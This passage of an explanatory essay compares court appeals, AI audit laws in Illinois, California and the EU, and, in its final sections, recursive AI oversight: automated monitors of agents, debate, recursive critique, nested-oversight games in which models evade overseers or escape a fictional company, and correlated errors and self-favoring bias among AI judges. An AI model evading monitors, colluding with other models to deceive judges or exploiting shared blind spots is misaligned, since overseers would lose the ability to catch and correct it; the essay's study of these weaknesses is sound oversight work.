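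It is hard to punish the justices for a bad decision, because they have protections that members of the PCAOB lack. The justices hold office for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. The House impeached Justice Samuel Chase over his conduct on the bench, but the Senate acquitted him in 1805. Chief Justice Roberts explains in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* that many senators thought disapproval of a judge's decisions was not a valid reason to remove him.

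### A 75% reversal rate

The U.S. Supreme Court received 3,856 cases in its 2024–25 term and heard arguments in 73, according to its own report. *The Statistics* (2025), an annual count in the Harvard Law Review, includes petitions left over from earlier terms. By its count, the Court considered 4,021 petitions and granted 68, or 1.7%.

The Court issued full opinions in 59 of the cases it had chosen to hear. It reversed the lower court in 31, affirmed it in 15, and vacated the decision in 13, which usually means sending the case back for the lower court to reconsider. The justices therefore rejected the lower court's decision, at least in part, in about 75% of these cases. That is close to the average reversal rate since 2007, which Ballotpedia puts at 71%.

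The Court heard fewer cases the following term, 59 according to Ballotpedia's *Federal judicial vacancy count released for July 2026* (2026). Buehler (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low* that the Court had not heard so few since the Civil War.

A 75% reversal rate mostly reflects how the justices choose cases, not how often lower courts are wrong. The justices have little reason to spend their time on a decision that they expect to affirm, unless they want to settle a question on which lower courts disagree. The 44 decisions they rejected amount to about 1% of the petitions they considered. The lower courts' error rate across these cases could be anywhere from about 1%, if every decision the justices declined to review was right, to nearly 100%, if every one was wrong.

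Reversal rates for individual courts are even less informative. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) shows that the justices reversed all four decisions they reviewed from the Ninth Circuit, the court of appeals for the western states. That court handles thousands of appeals a year. Similarly, in its 2025–26 term, the Texas Supreme Court reversed in at least 83% of the cases it took from each of the state's courts of appeals, according to Mondaq's *By The Numbers* (2026).

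Reversal is much rarer when the higher court does not choose its cases. In the year to September 2025, the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and part of New England, reversed 14.4% of the decisions it reviewed, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* (2025). Even this rate does not measure how often trial courts err, because losing parties decide which judgments to appeal. Estimating that would require re-examining judgments chosen at random, as PCAOB inspectors do with some audits.

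### Letting the loser decide

Reviewing chosen cases can be a good way to correct errors, even though it is a poor way to measure them. The losing party often knows whether the judge made a mistake. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals use this knowledge to reduce errors cheaply, since the higher court hears only some cases. Spending money on appeals may therefore be better than spending it on improving trials.

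An example with invented numbers shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose trial courts decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. Only the 100 wronged parties appeal, and the appeals court corrects 80% of the errors, which leaves 20. If those 20 parties appeal to another equally good court, 4 errors remain, and a third appeal leaves about 1. Across the three rounds, the appeals courts rehear a total of 124 cases.

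Now suppose that every loser appeals, and that appeals courts wrongly reverse 5% of correct judgments. The first appeal still corrects 80 errors, but it creates 45 new ones among the 900 correct judgments. With the 20 errors it fails to correct, that leaves 65.

| Round of appeals | Errors if only wronged parties appeal | Errors if every loser appeals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| First | 20 | 65 |
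| Second | 4 | 60 |
| Third | About 1 | 59 |

In the last column, further appeals soon stop helping because each round creates about as many errors as it corrects. The courts also have to rehear 3,000 cases instead of 124.

Letting losing parties choose which cases to appeal also works much better than having the higher court pick cases at random. If the court reheard 100 of the 1,000 cases this way, about 10 would contain errors. It would correct 8 of those but wrongly reverse 4 or 5 correct judgments. This is why Shavell thinks disappointed litigants, rather than the higher court, should have the right to start an appeal.

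The argument works only if people who deserved to lose decide not to appeal. Suppose the probabilities are the same and $100,000 is at stake. A wronged party would expect to gain $80,000 by appealing, and a party who rightly lost would expect $5,000. If an appeal costs $10,000, only the wronged party should bring one.

In practice, the cost of appealing does not neatly separate people with strong cases from people with weak ones. A prisoner serving 30 years might reasonably appeal on a 5% chance, while someone with a good case may be unable to afford a lawyer. People without lawyers filed half of the 41,824 cases that reached the regional courts of appeals in the year to September 2025. In 2024–25, the Supreme Court agreed to hear 4.7% of petitions from people who paid the filing fee, but only 4 of the 2,652 from people too poor to pay, many of them prisoners. Those who couldn't pay may have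 had weaker cases on average, but they also had less help explaining strong ones.

Edward Schwartz raises a subtler problem in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge can infer from the appeal itself that the judgment was wrong and reverse it without reading anything. But then every loser would appeal, and the inference would no longer hold. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defends his assumption that appeals judges consider only what happened at the trial. He argues that judges are supposed to behave this way, and that having to give reasons based on the trial record makes it harder for them to do otherwise.

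Appeals also need a loser who suspects that something went wrong. A company and its auditor may both be happy with a lenient audit opinion, and the investors it misleads don't know they have a reason to complain. Someone therefore has to look for bad audits, whereas courts can mostly wait for complaints. Appeals have the same weakness when a prosecutor hides evidence, because the defendant may know he is innocent without knowing that the evidence exists.

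### Top courts as auditors

Appeals statistics omit the errors that judges avoid because they fear reversal. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal improves decisions, and costs little if judges can predict which rulings would be appealed.

The threat of reversal can deter judges even though the Supreme Court reviews few cases, because lawyers draw the justices' attention to the worst departures from the Court's rulings. If a flagrant departure has a 50% chance of review, reversal has to hurt a judge about twice as much as getting his own way pleases him. If the Court chose cases at random and the chance of review were 1.7%, reversal would have to hurt about 59 times as much. It is unlikely to hurt that much, because a reversed judge loses some reputation but keeps his job.

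Two papers from 2000 treat a top court as an auditor of lower ones. One of them, Matthew Spitzer and Eric Talley's *Judicial Auditing*, compares two reasons for reviewing a lower judge's decisions, which are that the judge may be careless or may be biased. A top court worried about carelessness should review decisions in both directions about equally, while one worried about bias should focus on decisions that go the way the lower judge leans. One-sided review is therefore some evidence that the top court is policing lower judges' politics.

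Charles Cameron, Jeffrey Segal and Donald Songer developed the second idea in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*. In their model, the lower court knows all the facts of a case, but the top court sees only some of them unless it takes the case. If a liberal lower court upholds a police search, a conservative top court can leave the decision alone, because a liberal judge would uphold only a clearly lawful search. If the same judge throws out the evidence, he may have been following the law or his own preferences, so the top court sometimes takes the case to find out. Search cases from 1972 to 1986, when the U.S. Supreme Court was moving to the right, supported the model's predictions.

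In these models, an "error" is a decision that the top court would not have made, which is different from a wrong decision. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reported that the justices found fault with appeals courts less often in 2025–26. Attorneys told Overley that appeals judges were probably becoming better attuned to the Court's conservative majority. If so, the auditing worked, but it may or may not have made the lower courts' decisions more accurate.

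The justices can also audit more cases by spending less time on each. Vladeck reports in *The Term of the Summary Reversal* that by June 2026 they had reversed eight decisions that term without full written arguments or a hearing, up from two the term before and none the term before that. Vladeck (2026), in *Closing the Book on OT2025*, counts 133 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications. Quick rulings make the threat of review more credible, but they also give the justices less chance to notice their own mistakes, which matters more for them than for lower judges because nobody reviews their work.

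### Finality without infallibility

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953), four Black prisoners whom North Carolina had sentenced to death argued that racism had tainted the selection of their juries. After state courts upheld their convictions, the prisoners asked federal courts to review them through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. The justices agreed that federal courts could reconsider such constitutional claims, but ruled against all four men.

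Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that federal courts were giving convicts what amounted to a new trial. He wrote that judges on different courts tend to have different outlooks, so some reversals are inevitable and do not prove that the higher court is right. He said of the justices that "we are infallible only because we are final", and that a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse many of their own reversals.

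Paul Bator, a Harvard law professor, turned this thought into a general argument in *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963). He concluded that the legal test should be whether the prisoner had a full and fair hearing. If he had, federal courts should generally leave the verdict alone. Bator reasoned that if a state could hold a prisoner only when his conviction was correct, nobody could ever be sure that the detention was lawful. Any court that checks the conviction may also be mistaken, which starts the oversight regress, and no procedure can prove its own correctness. He also worried that judges would take less care if they expected someone else to have the last word.

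The argument shows that review has to stop somewhere, but not that it should stop after one fair hearing. A fair hearing can still produce a false verdict, for example when an honest witness identifies the wrong man. Bator's test, like other forms of process review, can miss this kind of error.

The appeals arithmetic is a better guide to when a case should stay closed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and every prisoner gets another hearing, with the same chances of correction and error as before. The new hearings correct 40 errors and create 47 or 48, so they do slightly more harm than good. For this reason, Jackson's super-Supreme Court would probably be a waste of time unless its judges were better than the ones below. But if a new DNA test also caught 80% of the errors and wrongly cleared only one guilty person in 1,000, it would leave about 11 errors instead of 50. New evidence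 of this quality is a good reason to reopen a case, however many courts have already considered it.

### The price of a deadline

The state supreme court refused to consider the appeals of two of the prisoners in *Brown v. Allen* because their lawyers completed them one day after the 60-day deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the missed deadline also barred the federal courts from hearing their claims. Deadlines have to fall somewhere, but reading these appeals would have been a small burden on the courts compared with the risk of executing someone after an unconstitutional trial.

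Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in *Fay v. Noia*. New York had convicted Charles Noia and two other men of murder in 1942, using coerced confessions. The other two appealed and eventually went free. Noia had let his deadline to appeal pass, perhaps because a new trial could have ended in a death sentence, and was still in prison. The justices ruled for him, holding that ordinary ideas of finality could not defeat federal protection of personal liberty. His case also shows the risk of relying on the losing party to report errors, since someone who was wronged may have good reason not to appeal.

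The law has since moved back toward finality. A U.S. Department of Justice report from the 1980s recommended abolishing federal habeas corpus for state prisoners or limiting it as far as possible. The Supreme Court later abandoned *Fay*'s lenient treatment of missed deadlines. In 1996, Congress set a one-year filing deadline for state prisoners and told federal judges to defer to most state rulings.

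These limits matter because a fairly large number of people are wrongly convicted. The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded more than 3,000 exonerations in the United States since 1989. Many of the convictions rested on factual errors, such as a mistaken identification or a false confession, which are the errors appeals judges are least willing to revisit.

People outside the courts can correct some of the courts' mistakes. A governor or the President can pardon a prisoner without waiting for a judge to admit an error. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court described clemency as the traditional remedy for a prisoner who finds evidence of innocence too late for the courts to consider it. But officials do not have to grant clemency or explain their decisions, and they seldom gain votes by freeing a convicted murderer.

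Legislators can create exceptions to finality. Every state, for example, now lets at least some prisoners seek DNA testing after conviction. Legislators can also change a law that they think judges have misread, though this may come too late for the person who lost. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to sue Goodyear, her employer, for paying her less than men. Congress changed the rule in 2009, but she never recovered the lost pay. If the Court has misread the Constitution, legislators have to amend it, which is much harder.

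The justices can also overrule an earlier decision, as they did with *Humphrey's Executor* after 91 years, so Jackson's joke about infallibility is true only of the individual case. *Plessy v. Ferguson* upheld racial segregation on trains in 1896, and the Court rejected its reasoning in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. The later ruling did not clear Homer Plessy, who had pleaded guilty to sitting in a whites-only car and paid a fine. Louisiana's governor pardoned him in 2022, almost a century after his death.

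## Who will check the auditors of AI companies

Congress created the PCAOB after audits had failed publicly, and let the SEC oversee rating agencies just as their ratings began to collapse. Legislators are now deciding who should oversee the auditors of AI companies before most of those audits have begun.

For now, AI companies largely set the terms on which outsiders examine them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Companies that share more usually do so under private contracts, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. An assessor who wants access to a company's next model has some reason to be lenient when assessing the current one.

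### Illinois requires audits

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first U.S. state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on these companies but did not require audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has done so.

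The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company can hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes this year's report.

The Act does not assign anyone to license or inspect these auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but no official has to confirm it, and the Act's penalties apply to developers. The audit report must name the people who did the audit and describe their methods and conflicts of interest, which gives outsiders some basis for judging the audit. However, the developer may remove trade secrets and security information from the published report and from the copies it sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

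The rules on access would also make the auditors harder to inspect later. A company may require its auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. PCAOB inspectors judge an audit mainly from its working papers. If an AI company's auditor leaves without notes, an inspector will have few records to review.

Even a perfect auditor could give a clean report to a company with a weak plan. The Act lists ten topics that the plan must address but leaves details to the company, such as what abilities would make a model dangerous. Some failures will be discovered without an audit, because developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities. But an incident discredits an audit only after the harm has occurred, as a bankruptcy does in financial auditing.

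### California registers auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who assess AI systems. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law on AI.

To register, an auditor must describe its services and procedures, including any standards it applies. The state does not test whether the procedures work, and the register must include a statement that listing is not an endorsement.

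The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, though they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year, which would have reduced the temptation to be lenient in the hope of a job.

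The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint, and can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to respond. The law does not provide for routine inspections, although the agency can write further rules. A company with a lenient auditor is unlikely to complain, and the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company. Complaints are therefore most likely to come from the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator could examine it.

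Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The board already oversees accountants, but it has far more experience with company accounts than with AI models.

The second law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), establishes how "independent verification organizations" can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive (2026). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), regards the two laws as preparation for future audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

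Illinois will require audits without regulating the auditors. California will regulate auditors, and the same firms may well work in both states, but California's register covers only audits for compliance with California law. California's law on leading AI developers does not require an audit.

### Notified bodies and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act has a more complete system for overseeing auditors. Before selling certain high-risk systems, including some facial recognition systems, a developer may need approval from a "notified body", usually a private testing firm that the developer chooses and pays. A national authority decides which firms qualify, monitors them and can withdraw their status. Governments may instead have their national accreditation bodies assess and monitor the firms. These bodies evaluate one another, so the final check can be peer review.

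But this system mostly does not cover the companies Illinois is worried about. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly, without notified bodies, and developers can assess their own systems for most other high-risk uses, such as hiring. The high-risk rules have also been postponed until December 2027. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) adds that the Act offers little guidance on who should take part in the audits it calls for or what to examine.

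American companies have also made promises that go beyond the law. Several signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. An embedded evaluator could see problems as they arise, much as an inspector general can inside a government department. But an inspector general has a statutory role and reports to Congress, whereas an embedded evaluator depends on a promise the company can withdraw. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard in place of its own Act only if that standard requires equivalent audits, so a voluntary accord would not qualify.

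### Proposals for an auditor of auditors

Two groups of researchers have proposed giving AI auditors an overseer like the PCAOB. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) base their proposal for an audit oversight board on a survey of audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They compare how each system handles five matters:

- who or what gets audited, and against which criteria
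- how independent the auditors are, including who selects and pays them
- what access and legal protection the auditors have
- what qualifications and methods they need
- what has to happen after the audit, such as publication

Every system in the survey gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which AI auditors have often struggled to get. A board could have the most influence over auditors' independence and qualifications, because it could refuse to accredit those who did not meet its standards.

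Raji and colleagues also show why official auditors should not be the only auditors. The U.S. government's regular tests of facial recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had drawn attention to them. For years, the testers had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. If a board gave access only to auditors it accredited, it might exclude the people most likely to notice such an omission.

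Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit board that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the board's standards, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB's rules. Until the board exists, they suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the auditors' work. Their summary does not settle who could dismiss the board's members, which proved very important at the PCAOB.

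Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4.

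These labels would be useful because a clean report at level 1 is weak evidence about a company that is willing to mislead its auditor. Without them, readers might give that report the same weight as one from a deeper audit, just as investors treated AAA mortgage securities like AAA corporate bonds.

Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a new version of a model can make a report misleading within days or weeks. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, whereas Illinois requires an audit only once a year.

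Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence with standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and with waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but do not think audits must wait until companies stop paying for them. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement. This is a reason to read the proposal critically, although these contributors also know better than most people what companies refuse to show outside testers.

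### Paying auditors for what they catch

Bova (2024) warns in *Both eyes open* that a government trying to improve audits can drive good auditors out of the market if it rewards auditors for each violation they find.

In Bova's model, an auditor chooses whether to invest in good methods. AI companies can see how good the auditor is before they decide whether to take risks, but the government cannot. If good auditors catch enough violations, some companies will behave safely when they face a good auditor and take risks when they don't. A good auditor then has no violations to catch and earns no reward.

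Suppose good methods cost an auditor 1 and the government offers a reward of 4. One option is to pay it for catching a violation. The other is to pay it always, unless the government later finds a violation that the auditor missed. If it finds half of the missed violations, the auditor's average earnings are:

| Auditor | Companies' behavior | Paid for catches | Paid unless a miss is found |
|---|---|---|---|
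| Good | Safe | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Poor | Unsafe | 0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |

Paying auditors for the unsafe behavior they catch makes poor auditing more profitable than good auditing, even though good auditing would have made the companies safe. Bova calls such payments "Adversarial Incentives" and recommends "Vigilant Incentives" instead.

The second scheme depends on the government finding violations that auditors miss. The reward multiplied by the chance of finding a miss must exceed the extra cost of good methods. With a reward of 4, the government has to find more than a quarter of the misses. If it found only 2%, perhaps because it waited for accidents, the reward would have to exceed 50. Back-checks of a random sample of audits would raise that chance and so reduce the reward needed. Planted violations, like the missing cash in Rahman's restaurant, could also give good auditors something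 to catch at a safe company.

Illinois avoids adversarial incentives by forbidding payment by result. But a flat fee gives an auditor no reason to invest in good methods, because a poor auditor earns the same fee at lower cost. An auditor might still do good work to protect its reputation, especially if outsiders can learn about its mistakes.

The model is a simplification, with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Bova found that rewarding auditors helped less when the market had about ten AI companies, which is probably closer to the number at the frontier. Strict audits can also slow companies down when the risks are low. But the basic warning holds for any number of companies, because an auditor who deters violations will have fewer to report.

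### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that few people can do this work. AI companies are competing to hire the people who can test the latest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract to specialists. They would also give some legal protection to auditors who follow good practice. This might attract more auditors, but the protection should not cover careless work, because lawsuits are one way to expose bad auditors. Waiting periods involve a similar trade-off, because the people they exclude often know the company's systems best.

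Business groups object that nobody has settled what a good audit is. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". Research partly supports her. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on auditing AI systems together with their components and surroundings. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only 29% covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. The literature search ended in November 2024, so it missed nearly two years of work.

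Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that business could not function without audited accounts. His comparison shows why audits are valuable, but accountants have detailed rules to audit against. A better reply is that standards improve when auditors use them and others compare the results. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This qualification is a partial concession to Bennett's point, and it allows an auditor to choose an easy standard.

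Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on its premises, or have an AI system summarize them. Reading on the premises seems workable if the auditors can keep sealed notes there for a later inspector. A summary is riskier because the auditors would have to trust whoever built and ran the summarizer.

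Cost is a weaker objection in Illinois, where only companies with large revenues must be audited. But the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit costs more than that, a company could save money by skipping it, though it might face bad publicity and a lawsuit from the attorney general. The legislature could remove this incentive by tying the penalty to revenue.

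## Recursive AI oversight compared with the human institutions

Automated systems already do nearly all the checking of Anthropic's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor examined every action before the agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's billion or more decisions. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

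No human staff could read a billion decisions, so a company whose agents make that many has to automate most of the checking. Researchers have also proposed schemes, mainly for training new models, in which other AIs oversee the AI overseers.

### Two proposals from 2018

Reward modeling trains an AI system in two stages. A developer first collects people's reactions to the system's work and uses them to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like a given result. The developer then trains the system to produce results that the reward model scores highly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) for goals people understand but cannot easily write as a formula.

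The recursive version is for work that people cannot judge unaided. In the process that the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes, people train the first agent from their own feedback alone. That agent helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. For example, an agent that checks citations might help someone judge an agent that writes scientific reviews. People still give the feedback at every step, but they depend more and more on what the earlier agents point out. If the first agent overlooks one kind of false citation, people may reward the second for producing it.

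In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, like the paired auditors in Kofman and Lawarree's model. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed debates in ordinary language, but its one experiment used simple images.

The early theory also made the honest debater's job infeasible in some cases, because it might have to simulate another AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The proofs remove this objection, but they do not show that a tired human judge will follow the argument. The debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

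### Critiques of critiques

A manager often reads a subordinate's assessment of a proposal instead of the proposal. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judging an assessment is easier than judging the original work, and whether judging keeps getting easier with each further level of assessment.

Wen and colleagues' procedure starts with two answers to the same question. A critic reads both, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives their own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such critiques, then answers the question too. A third-level critic reads all of this plus two second-level critiques. A third-level critique takes about seven times the work of a single answer, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among seven answers.

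The first experiment used 32 university graduates and no AI. On high-school mathematics, single answers were right 66% of the time, critiques 83%, second-level critiques 91% and third-level critiques 94%. A majority vote among seven answers was right 86% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the extra work and the rest from the critiques. The test had 64 questions, so the rise from 91% to 94% amounts to two questions.

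The graduates then judged AI models on harder questions, which the models answered better than they did. The models wrote the answers and all the critiques up to the last level, where a person took over:

| Test and model | AI's own answers | People alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging second-level AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, smaller model | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
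| Math, larger model | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People who were less accurate than the AI on their own became more accurate than it once they could compare its answers. This is encouraging because it means an overseer can be useful without being as capable as the system it oversees. But the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows, and with so few questions, the differences between levels may be due to chance.

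Without people, the procedure mostly failed. When only one of two answers was right, the model Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 56% of the time as a first-level critic and 52% as a third-level critic. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1% to 2% of the time at any level. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better on these questions. The result for two wrong answers is still a warning, because a critic that relies on agreement between the systems below it will be misled whenever they make the same mistake.

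### A chain of slightly stronger models

Nested oversight tries to cross a large gap in ability by taking several smaller steps. Engels and colleagues estimated how often this would work by having AI models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to evade it:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
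| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates assume a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the last model on the Elo scale that chess players use. A player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11. The ratings of general ability came from a public leaderboard of chatbots. A judge in Debate who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, which helps explain why success looks much better there than in the other games.

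The chain succeeds only if every overseer in it wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Dividing a gap in ability into smaller steps makes each one easier to win, but more steps must then be won. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game when both sides are equally able. Under Engels and colleagues' formula, the chance of crossing a 400-point gap in ability is then 50% with one step, 58% with two, and 56% with three. Without that advantage, it is 9% with one step and 6% with two. Dividing the gap therefore helps when checking is easier than evading and hurts otherwise.

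Nested oversight differs from the chain above an audit firm. The PCAOB gives investors a second chance to learn of a bad audit, even if the SEC does its job badly. In nested oversight, each model that passes becomes the next overseer, so after a single failure, all the later checks depend on an untrustworthy model.

Engels and colleagues projected their results for a whole chain from single games instead of running one, and assumed that failures at different steps were independent. The models also misbehaved because they were told to. The low figures are therefore reasons to doubt these four games as methods of oversight, but weaker evidence about what a better method could do. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the evader more than the overseer, while in Debate it helped the judge more than the debaters. Developers could look for methods in which ability helps the overseer more, as in Debate,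 and the starting odds are better than a coin flip.

### Errors that every layer makes

Human institutions get some protection because people make different mistakes. Suppose three AI systems check the same work, and each misses 10% of the flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each system's misses are flaws that every system misses, those flaws make up 5% of the total. The other misses almost never coincide, so the combined miss rate is about 5%, or 50 times higher. Adding more systems with the same blind spot would not reduce it below 5%.

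Measuring shared errors takes some care, because accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

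A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random guesses would match a third of the time.

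More recent models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several groups of AI judges to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
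|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the middle row were built by three different companies, but their majority vote was only slightly more accurate than the average judge alone. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Adding more judges like these would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.56 no number of them provides more information than 1.8 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information, but the vote of the three strong models was still more accurate on these cases.

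These correlations may be too high, because some of the "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key. Where the key is wrong, every good judge disagrees with it. For judges who seem to err 8% of the time, a key with 2% of its entries wrong would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.23. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting the key made little difference, but they report that test for the small open models, which made far more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge shared errors, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason.

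People also share mistakes, as the rating agencies did about house prices. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which three AI models made predictions on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. By the same formula, even a large group of the models would be equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, and a large group of people to between 3 and 10. The gap is wide, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions.

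AI judges are also more lenient toward models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This bias has much the same effect as capture among people from the same profession, and using a judge from another company does not reliably prevent it.

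### Penalties and informants

An auditor who hides a client's fraud can lose money, lose their license or go to prison, but an AI model faces none of these penalties. Its developer can retrain it after a mistake, which may change its behavior more thoroughly than a fine would change a person's, but only if the developer notices the mistake. Auditors who think they might get caught have a reason to be careful before anyone finds an error, and it is uncertain how far training can produce the same caution in a model.

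Legislators can punish the company that uses a bad AI overseer, and a large enough penalty would preserve some of the deterrent. But a company that builds its own overseer has more power over it than an audited company has over its auditor. It can adjust the overseer's strictness directly, while an audited company would have to find another firm or hint that the contract is at risk.

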